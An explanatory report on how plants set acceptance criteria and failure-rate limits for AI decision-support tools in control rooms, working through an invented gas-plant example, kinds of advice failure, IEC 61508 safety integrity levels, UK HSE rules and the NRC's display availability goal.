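# Reliability thresholds for accepting AI decision-support tools in control rooms

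## What control-room decision-support tools do and what an acceptance criterion contains

A small team in a control room runs a power station, a gas plant, an electricity grid, a railway or a block of airspace. The operators watch screens that show pressures, flows, voltages or the positions of trains and aircraft, and alarms sound when a value leaves its normal range. They open valves, switch power lines, set routes or speak to pilots from the same desks. Most shifts are quiet, and the job is hardest when something breaks and the team has minutes to work out what it was.

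Developers are now building AI software for those minutes. An advisory tool gives an operator a diagnosis, warning, ranking or recommendation but cannot act on the plant itself. A plant that wants to use one must decide how often it may be wrong. Engineers record that decision as an acceptance criterion, a condition set before testing that the tool must meet before operators may use it. A complete criterion specifies the failure, the tolerated rate, the conditions and the required confidence.

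### Kinds of advisory tool

One fault in a process plant can set off an alarm flood, which is hundreds of alarms within a few minutes, nearly all of them caused by knock-on effects. Alarm-filtering software groups or hides the knock-on alarms so that the operator sees the ones closest to the cause. The danger is that it also hides an alarm the operator needs. Bye (2026), of the Norwegian research institute IFE, points out in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that operators often read alarms as a pattern to get an overview of the plant. Bye thinks that even a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) might help with this, as an addition to the operators' own analysis.

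Fault-diagnosis software also identifies the cause of a problem. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) describes how such software would use instrument readings in a nuclear plant to infer the type of transient, or disturbance, the reactor is going through. PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, is one such tool. It monitors a reactor's functions in real time and uses generative AI to give staff status updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Government-funded AI tool developed to help monitor and manage nuclear reactors*.

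Forecasting software estimates how a quantity will change. ThermalLimits.ai, which Blue Wave AI Labs developed with the utilities Constellation and Southern Nuclear, forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors (Nuclear News, *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*). In air traffic control, conflict-warning software projects flight paths and alerts the controller when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. Grid operators use outage-screening software, which simulates the loss of each line or generator in turn and lists the losses that would overload the remaining equipment. A trained model can speed up this screening by choosing which cases to simulate in full, but it may leave out a dangerous one.

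The newest decision-support tools are assistants built on language models. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe an operator who asks a chat window about the state of the plant instead of collecting the sensor readings by hand, which they call a fundamental shift in how operators work. Language models sometimes produce false statements in fluent prose. The researchers warn that an operator who misses such an error may draw a wrong conclusion about the plant, and that one who catches it may trust the tool less the next time, when it could be right.

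### What is in use in late 2026

AI has spread quickly in US nuclear plants, where it mostly handles documents. By October 2026, plant operators had been offered AI software for nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and had accepted it for most, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The startup Nuclearn counts more than 65 US partners. Its products search large collections of records so that staff can file regulatory paperwork faster or find out how a plant solved a similar problem before. According to IEEE Spectrum, humans supervise these language models, which "don't go anywhere near power plant operations."

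The other large product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon (2026) made available across the North American fleet in August. The company describes this as "scaled operational use", but the two functions that plants had piloted over the previous six months answer questions and search past operating experience. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) likewise describes NIVA as a way to get through massive amounts of documents. A third function, to guide users through technical troubleshooting, was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year.

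Some forecasting tools are also in routine use, but by engineers rather than control-room staff. Muhlheim and colleagues reported in 2023 that core designers at a utility were already using a Blue Wave model that predicts how much moisture a boiling water reactor's steam will carry. Those designers have weeks to notice a bad prediction, whereas a control-room operator may have minutes.

Tools for use closer to the operator are mainly prototypes and plans. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* relayed that PRO-AID had not entered any commercial nuclear plant by the spring of 2025. On 6 October 2026, Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported that Nuclearn will build operator decision support using data from the training simulators of a partner, GSE Solutions. The announcement names no plant as a user. Regulators are preparing too. The OECD's Nuclear Energy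 Agency brought experts together to work through a trial case of AI in real-time plant monitoring and published the results in 2026, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

Air traffic centres, by contrast, have for decades used conflict warnings calculated from flight geometry, and grid control rooms have for decades used outage screening calculated from the physics of the network. A trained model gives them a new way to produce a kind of advice they already use.

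The distinction between a document assistant and an advisory tool is also less clear than it appears from the deployment figures. Bye warns that a plant could connect a system for searching past events to the control room and use it to advise operators during an event. In that case, he argues, the plant should treat it like any other advisory system in the control loop, his term for the functions that directly influence the plant in real time. On that view, the proof a tool needs depends on who reads its output and when, so a troubleshooting assistant that an engineer consults the day after an upset needs far less proof than the same software on an operator's screen during the upset.

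### Advice and automatic protection

Modern plants automate their fastest decisions. Ordinary controllers hold levels and pressures steady, and a separate safety system shuts the plant down if a measurement crosses a set limit. Muhlheim and colleagues rank nuclear plant functions on five levels, from manual to autonomous operation. Their example of the top level is the scram, the automatic emergency shutdown of a reactor. "Operation by consent", where a machine acts once an operator approves, is in the middle. An advisory tool does less than this, because it cannot carry out an action even after the operator has approved it.

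Automatic systems handle events that need a fast response. In a serious loss of coolant, for example, emergency cooling has to start at once, and US regulators typically give a plant no credit in its safety analysis for manual actions that an event would require within 30 minutes. Operators, and the software that advises them, handle slower problems: a fault that develops over an hour, a condition that the automatic limits do not cover, or the recovery after a shutdown.

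Wrong advice can put a plant at risk even when a human makes the decision and an automatic system backs up the human. Washington Examiner's *Nuclear is being deployed to support AI* quotes the nuclear engineer Xingang Zhao on the difference between decision-making and decision support. That difference matters for who holds authority, but much less for risk. An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis will carry out the wrong procedure, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, makes this more likely. An operator who counts on a warning that never comes may lose the time he had to act. Each mistake that pushes the plant towards danger also places another demand on the shutdown system, which can fail.

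Operators can also override the automatic protection. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators throttled it back because they had misread the state of the reactor. A decision-support tool that displays a wrong diagnosis could lead operators to do the same, though no software misled them in 1979.

For these reasons Muhlheim and colleagues hold that even a system with no safety function needs an evaluation to show that its failure would not compromise one. Bye argues that where independent systems operate in parallel with the AI, the claim that the plant is safe can rest on those systems, so less has to be proved about the AI. This argument is sound as long as the systems are independent. If the advisory tool and the shutdown system share a pressure sensor, a fault in that sensor can cause wrong advice and a failure to shut down at the same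 time.

### An invented gas plant

The following example and its figures are invented. A gas-processing plant has about 10 upsets a year that end in an alarm flood. An advisory tool names the fault behind the flood and recommends a procedure, and the operator decides whether to follow it. The plant's owners will accept at most 1 major accident in 100,000 years from wrong advice, or 10^-5 a year. That rate is too low to observe at a single plant, but it is equivalent to an average of one such accident a year across 100,000 identical plants.

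Each upset is a demand, meaning an occasion when the tool's advice is needed. The tool therefore faces about 10 demands a year, so after five years the plant would have only about 50 cases for judging how good the advice is.

The plant also has an independent shutdown system with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.003, meaning that it would fail to act about 3 times in every 1,000 times it is needed. This puts it in the second of the four safety integrity levels (SILs), the reliability bands in the standard IEC 61508. In this example, the operator follows wrong advice with probability 0.3, and a wrong action leads to a dangerous state with probability 0.1.

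Upsets differ in kind and frequency. A compressor may trip several times a year, while a leaking valve that looks like an instrument fault may occur once in a decade. A tool's operational profile is the list of situations in which it is used, with the frequency of each. A tool can do well on common cases and badly on rare ones, so its overall failure rate depends on the profile as well as the software. The same software will therefore have a different failure rate at a plant with older valves.

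### The parts of a criterion

For this plant a well-formed criterion could read as follows.

> The tool fails if, during an alarm flood, it names the wrong fault or recommends a procedure that does not fit the fault. It may fail on at most 1 demand in 90. This limit applies to upsets that begin in normal production with all instruments in service. Testers who do not work for the developer will run the tool on simulated upsets, in the same proportions as they occur at the plant. The pass rule must reject a tool whose true failure rate is 1 in 90 at least 95 times in 100. If the tool does not pass, operators will work without it, and a corrected version will be tested on new scenarios.

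The opening sentence defines the failure clearly enough that two people could check the same record and agree on whether it occurred. The tolerated failure rate, 1 in 90, is calculated from the accident limit and the plant's other figures.

The unit of a failure rate, such as "per demand", matters as much as the number. Bye contrasts AI engineers who accept correct answers 94% of the time with nuclear process control, which he says needs failure rates "in the area of 10E-6", presumably one in a million, but he gives no unit. At 10 demands a year, one failure per million demands means one failure in 100,000 years, whereas one failure per million hours of continuous operation means one in about 114 years. A rate per demand suits a tool that operators consult during upsets, while a rate per hour suits software that monitors continuously, such as a conflict warning, because the occasions on which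 it might have failed are hard to count.

Bye's figure is also far stricter than 1 in 90. The looser number is acceptable for the gas plant only because the operator and the shutdown system can still prevent an accident when the advice is wrong. Without the shutdown system, the tool would have to be far more reliable to meet the same accident limit.

The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which the plant has accepted the tool, in this case normal production with all instruments in service. The plant has no evidence that the tool meets its limit during a start-up or while a pressure gauge is out for repair, so operators need to know when they are outside the envelope.

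The 95 times in 100 is the confidence level, which is how often the test procedure would correctly reject a tool whose true failure rate is at the tolerated limit. A criterion needs a confidence level because a bad tool can pass a short test by chance. A tool that fails on 1 demand in 20, four and a half times the limit, would still get 20 out of 20 simulated upsets right 36% of the time.

The test method belongs in the criterion because the same tool can score very differently on different sets of cases. Bye advises first deciding who the user is and what they will do with the output, then working with users to derive the system's testing requirements. He would apply the same requirements whatever technology the system uses. The last sentence of the criterion sets out what happens after a failed test. Unless a team has agreed to this in writing beforehand, it will find reasons why the limit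 was too strict when a tool it has worked on for two years narrowly misses.

A supplier's claim that a tool is "95% accurate" lacks this detail. A buyer cannot tell from it which cases the supplier counted, whether there were 40 or 4,000, whether they included the rare faults, or whether a harmless mix-up between two similar pumps counted the same as a missed gas leak. If 95 of every 100 test records came from ordinary running, a program that always displays "no fault" would score 95% and be useless in every upset. The figure is also unrelated to a 95% confidence level, although sales material makes the two easy to confuse. Even if it were exactly right for the gas plant's own upsets, the tool would still give a wrong diagnosis about once every two years, well over the plant's limit.

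## Defining what counts as a failure of the advice

The sample criterion for the gas plant is incomplete because it counts as failures only wrong faults and procedures that do not fit. A tool that displayed nothing during every alarm flood would pass with a perfect score, and a tool that always gave the right diagnosis ten minutes too late would also pass. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK nuclear regulator on trial uses of AI, explains that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point and make failures difficult to identify.

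Advice can be wrong, missing, late or out of date. A tool can also warn of an upset that is not happening, or give different answers to the same input. Each of these failures needs its own test, because a tool can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wrong advice is easiest to detect on a simulator, where the tester chooses the fault and so knows the right answer. With records from a real plant, the tester must rely on the investigators' conclusions, which may be wrong.

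The diagnosis and the procedure need separate scores. A tool that mistakes a stuck valve for a blocked filter may still recommend the right procedure if both faults require the operator to reduce the flow. The sample criterion treats this as a failure, which is strict but sensible, since the two faults may need different actions at the next upset. Many tools display a ranked list of likely faults, and for these the criterion must also state whether the true fault has to come first. Requiring first place is safer, because an operator with only minutes to act will probably start at the top of the list.

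Testers should also look for patterns in the errors. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a list of questions for examining an AI system's output, including whether its unacceptable responses have a persistent structure. Five errors that all involve the same valve point to a fault that the developer can fix or that the plant can exclude from the operating envelope, which the plant can't do if the errors are unrelated.

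A tool can fail to give advice by showing a message such as "cannot diagnose" or by leaving the screen blank. The message lets the operator start his own diagnosis at once, but he may lose time waiting if the screen is blank. Testers can score both failures by setting a time limit and recording what the screen shows when it expires.

A developer can reduce the number of wrong answers by making the tool decline difficult cases. Suppose the gas plant's tool is tested on 90 simulated upsets, answers 45 and gets one of those wrong. It has given wrong advice on 1 demand in 90, which is at the sample limit, but on 1 in 45 of the demands it answered. The criterion therefore needs a second limit, on the share of demands that the tool leaves unanswered. This limit can be looser, because an operator who knows he has no advice is no worse off than before the plant bought the tool, as long as he has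 kept his diagnostic skills.

### Late advice

Whether advice comes too late depends on the upset. Sherry and Bashatah define lateness in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* by comparing two times. The available operational time window runs from the event that makes action necessary to the accident that would follow if no one acted. The time on procedure starts at the same event and ends when the danger is over, so it includes noticing the problem, reacting, and waiting for the machine to respond. A run fails if the time on procedure is longer than the window.

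Their slides concern people who take over from highly automated cars and aircraft. They divide the number of late runs by the total and treat a rate below 0.1% as acceptable. They do not derive that limit, so a plant that uses it still needs its own justification. At the gas plant, with 10 demands a year, 0.1% would mean one late procedure in a century. The 0.1% limit is about 11 times stricter than the sample limit of 1 in 90.

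For an advisory tool, the tester works backwards from the end of the window to find when the advice must appear. To extend the invented example, suppose a leak will bring the plant to a dangerous state 15 minutes after the first alarm. The operator needs 2 minutes to read and check the advice and 6 minutes to carry out the procedure, and the plant needs 3 minutes to respond. The advice must therefore appear within 4 minutes of the alarm. If a faster leak leaves only 12 minutes, the advice must appear within 1 minute, so a tool that takes 90 seconds passes in the first case but fails in the second.

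Average times are not enough, because both the window and the operator's speed vary. If the spare time is normally distributed with a mean of 4 minutes and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, about 2.3% of runs will finish late, which is 23 times the limit on the slides. Sherry and Bashatah warn that the time a procedure takes can have a long tail, particularly when automation suddenly hands control to a person, which would raise the true figure.

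Some upsets develop too fast for any advice to help. Sherry and Bashatah analyzed ten rear-end collisions and judged that in seven the driver could not have intervened successfully, because avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than 0.7 g. If an upset at a plant gives the operator less time than the procedure takes, even instant advice comes too late, and the plant should leave that upset to the automatic protection.

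Simulator tests can also make operators look faster than they are. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while a pilot on a routine flight expects none. According to the slides, the standard assumption of a 3-second reaction time comes from US guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A fair test of late advice would therefore hide upsets within long periods of normal operation.

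Advice that appears on time may still take too long to understand. Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary air traffic system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the runway schedule. The example was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a controller under high workload missed a chance to give an aircraft with a fuel emergency an earlier landing. In their analysis, the recommendation can fail because the controller cannot understand it or takes too long to do so. After several such experiences, a controller may ignore the tool or follow its recommendations without understanding them. The measured time should therefore run until the operator has understood the advice, which a tester can check by pausing the simulation and asking the operator what they are about to do and why.

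### False warnings

The gas plant's tool gives advice only after an alarm flood has started. Suppose its developer adds a function that checks once an hour whether an upset is developing, and that one is developing in 10 of the year's 8,760 hours. If the function warns in 99% of those hours and in 1% of the others, it will produce an average of 9.9 true warnings and 87.5 false ones a year. Only about 10% of its warnings will be true.

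Better detection barely helps, because even if the tool detected every upset, only about 10% of its warnings would be real. Nearly all the improvement has to come from giving fewer false warnings in hours without an upset, as this table shows for the same detection rate of 99%.

| False warnings as a share of quiet hours | False warnings a year | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.5 | 10% |
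| 0.1% | 8.8 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 92% |

False warnings need their own limit, separate from the limit on missed upsets, partly because operators who receive mostly false warnings may stop responding to the real ones. The limit should be a number per year or per shift. A percentage is misleading because the number of false warnings it allows depends on how often the software makes a judgement. A false-warning rate of 1% means about one every four days if the software judges hourly, but about 14 a day if it judges every minute.

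Most warning software has an adjustable threshold, and a more sensitive setting catches more real upsets but also gives more false warnings. ONR calls the chosen balance the operating point and advises considering it when writing the requirements. Its report includes a trial of software that looks for defects in X-ray-style images of welds, with a target of detecting 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence. That target covers only missed defects, so a program that flagged every weld would meet it. The false flags would mean extra work for the human radiographer, who has time to look again. A control-room operator may not have that time, so the tool's supplier should have to meet the limits on both missed upsets and false warnings at the same setting.

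To count false warnings, testers need a rule for matching warnings to upsets. They might count a warning as correct if the upset begins within the next hour, and treat repeated warnings about one event as a single warning. In live operation, an operator may act on a correct warning and prevent the upset, which leaves the same record as a false warning. Testers can avoid this problem by replaying recorded data or by using a simulator in which nobody responds.

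### Stale output that looks live

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, in the network of the utility FirstEnergy. Shortly after 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm software in the company's control room stopped working without any sign of a fault. The operators saw no new alarms and assumed that nothing was wrong.

Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and the operators received no alarm for any of them. Technical staff restarted the failed computers that ran the alarm software, but did not check with the operators whether the alarms had come back. Neighbouring grid operators telephoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff could not reconcile these reports with their own screens. By the time they understood that their alarms had failed, they had little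 chance of stopping the collapse. The joint US-Canada task force that investigated the blackout listed FirstEnergy's inadequate awareness of the state of its own network among the main causes.

The software was conventional, but an AI tool can fail in the same way. If its data feed freezes, the last diagnosis may stay on the screen as though it were current. A frozen pressure reading is also hard to tell from a steady one, so the tool may keep calculating new diagnoses from old data.

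Testers can provoke this failure by freezing each input in turn, then halting the software itself, while a simulated upset develops. The tool fails if the screen still presents old output as live after a set time. The screen should show the age of the oldest reading behind the advice, because a clock on the display can keep running after the data has stopped. A separate program can also send the tool a known test case every few minutes and raise an alarm if the tool does not return the right answer.

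How long the failure goes unnoticed matters as much as how often it happens. If the gas plant's tool stops silently once a year and nobody notices for a week, it will be out of action for 1.9% of the year, and so for about 1.9% of upsets. That alone exceeds the sample limit of 1 in 90. If an alarm reveals the stoppage within an hour, the share falls to about 0.01%.

### Different answers to the same input

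A language model may give two different answers when an operator asks the same question twice. Larwood and colleagues distinguish this variability from instability, where a small change in input causes a large change in output. In their air traffic example, an unstable tool keeps changing the recommended landing sequence after minor updates, and the controller cannot act on a plan that may be different a moment later. Their simplest example is a light that turns green above 50% and red below it, which will flicker if the reading hovers around 50%.

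The tester checks for variability by running each scenario several times without changing anything. He checks for instability by shifting the readings by less than the normal error of the instruments. The tool fails either test if the recommended action changes, but not if only the wording changes.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how consistent an agent's results are across repeated runs of the same task. They ran each task five times and scored it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. They then average the scores over all tasks. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, explains and corrects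 the error.

A high consistency score does not mean that the answers are right. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of general research questions, lists one system with 12.9% accuracy and another with 79.2%, and both score 0.84 for consistency. The consistency formula also ignores differences between wrong answers. A tool that named a pump as the cause of a fault on one run and a valve on the next, when the cause was a leak, would count as perfectly consistent. A control-room test should therefore compare the recommended actions across runs as well as check whether they were correct.

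### Separating reliability from accuracy

Consistency is one of four dimensions into which Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The other three are:

- Robustness, which they measure by dividing accuracy under disturbed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum score of 1. They rephrased instructions, changed data formats and made software connections fail.
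- Predictability, which covers two properties of the system's stated confidence. Calibration is high if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a successful task received a higher confidence than a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5.
- Safety, which combines how often the system breaks set rules with how severe the violations are.

The tests covered 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, using GAIA and τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk for an airline. The models are agents, so unlike an advisory tool they can carry out actions such as issuing refunds. The following scores are from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

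| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, but consistency barely changed and the share of tasks without a violation fell slightly. With only 26 tasks in this version of the test, small differences mean little. Across all 15 models, however, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. On GAIA, the newer models estimated their average success rate better but were not noticeably better at identifying which of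 their answers were wrong. This is a serious weakness in a control room, where an operator needs to know whether to trust a particular diagnosis.

The robustness scores also need careful interpretation. Claude 3 Haiku scored perfectly for rephrasing because it had little accuracy to lose. Most models also scored close to 1 when software connections failed, but nearly all the injected faults were obvious, such as timeouts, error messages and empty responses. None was a valid-looking response containing old data, so these results are no evidence that a tool would cope with a frozen sensor.

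Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. A plant should likewise require the tool to meet each limit separately, so that good consistency cannot make up for late advice.

They also argue that reliability matters less when a person reviews the output, since an inconsistent suggestion is then "merely annoying, not dangerous". That is reasonable for a programmer who can test suggested code before using it, but less convincing for an operator during an alarm flood, who may have no time to check the advice and no safe way to try it out.

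### Scoring answers when several are acceptable

A language model's advice is harder to mark than the output of fault-diagnosis software that picks from a fixed list, because the model writes free text, and two answers that recommend different steps in a different order may both be safe. Requiring an exact match with a reference answer would fail good advice, while marking on a general impression of quality would pass a fluent answer with one dangerous step.

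A panel of experienced operators and process engineers can settle much of what counts as a failure before the test by writing down, for each scenario, what an acceptable answer must and must not contain. Suppose a compressor at the gas plant has tripped because its inlet valve closed. The panel might require the answer to identify the closed valve and tell the operator to keep the compressor stopped. It might forbid advice to restart the compressor or bypass the trip. An answer fails if it omits a required point or includes a forbidden one, and the graders ignore everything else. If the panel cannot agree on the required actions, the scenario is unsuitable for a pass-or-fail test.

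The answer key needs checking as well. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong reference answers. Accuracy was considerably higher on those 26 than on the full set. Their GAIA test could have inflated accuracy instead, because some systems could find the correct answers in a file or on the internet until the researchers blocked access.

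At least two graders should then mark every answer independently, without knowing whether it came from the tool, an earlier version or a human operator. The percentage of answers they agree on can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each grader fails 5 answers out of 100, but they fail only 1 answer in common. They agree on 92 of the 100, but two graders who each failed 5% of answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by 1 minus the chance agreement. Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement.

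Disagreement between graders can decide whether the tool passes. If an answer counts as a failure only when both graders object, the tool has failed on 1 answer in 100, which is below the sample limit of 1 in 90. If one objection is enough, it has failed on 9 in 100, about eight times the limit. The criterion should set the rule in advance, for example by counting every objection as a failure unless a third expert, who does not know which grader objected, overturns it and gives a written reason.

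A language model can grade far more answers than a panel, but its mistakes affect the measured failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge violations and their severity, and they acknowledge that this raises its own reliability concerns. Severity ratings also depend on where the cut-offs are set. The researchers told GPT-4o that 6 to 8 points out of 10 meant high severity, but their final metric counted those scores as medium and gave them half the maximum weight. A plant that uses an automatic grader should have people re-mark a random sample of the answers it passed, since any dangerous recommendation the grader missed will be among them.

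## Failure rates that industries and regulators already set

Once a plant has defined what counts as a failure, it has to decide how often the tool may fail. Several industries have used published failure rates for decades, and a plant buying an advisory tool will probably look there first for a number to copy. Few of these rates apply to software that only gives advice, because most limit failures of the automatic safety system that backs up the operator, or accidents across a whole service such as Europe's air traffic.

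When converted to failures per hour, the strictest of these figures is more than 10,000 times as strict as the gas plant's limit of 1 in 90. Both can be reasonable, because the stricter one applies to equipment whose failure leads directly to disaster.

### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software. *Functional safety*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists industry-specific standards based on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 61513 for nuclear power plants. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, each with one failure limit per demand and another per hour.

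| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10 to 100 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The limit per demand applies to a safety function that the plant needs at most once a year, and the hourly limit applies to one that it needs more often or all the time, as HSE's *Control systems* explains. That guidance gives 10^-6 as the lowest PFD for SIL 4, ten times lower than the bottom of the band in the table. It was written when parts of the standard were still drafts, so the table's band is safer to use.

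These limits apply to the safety system's complete function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve that closes, including the power and air supplies it needs.

If a supplier wanted to give the advisory tool a SIL as well, the hourly column would apply, because the tool faces 10 demands a year. A tool that fails on 1 demand in 90 would then fail once in nine years, or about 1.3 × 10^-5 times an hour, which is too often even for SIL 1. A supplier who used the PFD column by mistake would get 0.011 and wrongly grade the tool as a good SIL 1.

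A SIL also requires much more than a low failure rate. HSE notes that the standard covers how the hardware tolerates faults, how much of the system checks itself, and how the developers write the software. A trained model that fails twice in 100 simulated upsets has a failure rate within the SIL 1 band, but that result doesn't show that it is a SIL 1 system. The standard's 2010 edition rarely mentions AI, but its tables of software techniques include a recommendation against AI-based fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

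### Process plants

Engineers sometimes count a process plant's ordinary control system as protection, since it may correct a fault before the shutdown system has to act. According to the consultancy Kenexis's podcast on functional safety, clause 9.3 of IEC 61511 lets them claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the control system. If an accident would happen once in 100 years without that system, they can claim a rate no lower than once in 1,000 years with it.

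The clause also allows at most two such credits per accident scenario, and each must be independent. Kenexis says that a controller on hot standby, ready to take over when the first one breaks, does not count as redundancy. The same reasoning suggests that a second copy of an AI tool should earn no extra credit, because both copies would make the same mistakes.

The cap affects an advisory tool only if a plant's owners count the tool's good advice as protection. The owners of the invented gas plant do not. They ask only how many accidents wrong advice would cause, and another limit matters more for that question.

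HSE does not accept a claimed failure rate below 10^-5 an hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for a control system that has no safety role. If a plant needs a lower rate to show that its risk is tolerable, the system becomes safety-related and has to meet stricter requirements. HSE's definition of a control system is broad enough to include systems that give operators information about the state of the plant, so it could well cover an advisory tool.

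The gas plant's tool narrowly avoids the stricter requirements, because its limit of 1 in 90 allows one failure in nine years. If the owners tightened the limit to 1 in 120, the tool could fail only once in 12 years, and HSE's rule would make it safety-related. Developers would then need design evidence that they struggle to produce for a trained model. The rule limits the reliability that the plant may claim in its safety argument, so the tool can still perform better than claimed. Plants that want to avoid the extra work have a reason to claim less from the tool and rely more on their shutdown systems, which is probably the right incentive.

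A tool below that line still faces scrutiny. Wrong advice during an upset can place more demands on a safety system. Where a non-safety system's failures could do this, HSE expects designers to have considered how and how often it fails, and to have kept the two systems separate.

The rules for alarms start from the same factor of ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors of chemical, oil and gas sites, treats a sensor, its alarm, the operator's response and the valve the operator closes as one function. If the plant claims that this function reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, the function counts as low-integrity. If the plant claims more, the whole function, including the operator, becomes a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. Either way, the alarm needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary one.

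A tool that advises the operator how to respond to such an alarm becomes a link in this chain. According to HSE, an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10. Suppose the operator also depends on advice that is wrong on 1 demand in 90, and that wrong advice always makes the response fail. The chain then fails on about 11% of demands even if the sensor and the valve are perfect, so it misses the tenfold reduction the plant may have claimed before it bought the tool.

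HSE allows an operator failure rate as low as 1 in 100 where a site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitors the results. Both figures cover an operator's failure to act correctly when action is needed. They don't measure how often an operator notices that advice is wrong, so they cannot replace the probability of 0.3 in the gas plant example.

The British process industry also has a widely used guide to alarms, known as EEMUA 191. Its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. HSE summarises what an earlier edition recommended for safety-related alarms:

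- Engineers should design the alarm system to SIL 1 or 2 and keep it independent of the process control system.
- The alarm should stay in view for as long as it is active, with the highest priority.
- Each alarm should have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and operators should train in it.
- The plant should state and verify its claims about the operators' workload and performance.

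The SIL requirement applies to the alarm system, so it covers an advisory tool only if the tool is part of that system. The requirement for an invariant response is harder for language models to meet than any of the numerical requirements in this section. A tool that writes a new recommendation for each upset cannot meet it, but one that picks from approved procedures comes closer. For the few alarms that the plant's safety argument depends on, operators should probably follow the fixed procedure whatever the tool recommends.

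### Nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has one published, binding figure for a system very similar to an advisory tool. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted every control room to have a safety parameter display system, a screen that brings together the few measurements an operator needs to judge whether the reactor is safe. Like an advisory tool, it cannot act on the plant.

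The NRC's criteria for this display, NUREG-0696, set an unavailability goal of 0.01, which means the display should be out of action for at most 1% of the time that the reactor is above cold shutdown, the state in which it is shut down and cool. During cold shutdown the goal is 0.2. The Commission described the document as "general guidance only" when it approved it, according to NRC's *Functional Criteria for Emergency Response Facilities* (1981), the letter that sent it to the plants. The 0.01 figure is therefore a design goal for the operator aid itself, but it is less binding than a regulation.

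For a reactor that runs all year, 1% downtime is about 88 hours. The NRC counts planned maintenance as downtime and allows up to 16 hours of maintenance per quarter. A plant that used the full allowance would have about 24 hours a year left for breakdowns. Downtime also includes periods when the display works badly because of damaged equipment or missing sensor data.

The list of what counts as downtime does not include wrong conclusions drawn from good data. A display could therefore be available 99.9% of the time, give its users wrong conclusions every day, and still meet the goal. The NRC's 0.01 happens to be close to the gas plant's 1 in 90, but the two numbers have almost nothing else in common. A plant could use the NRC's figure as its limit for the share of demands on which the tool gives no advice. With 10 upsets a year, the tool would then give no advice in about one upset every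 ten years.

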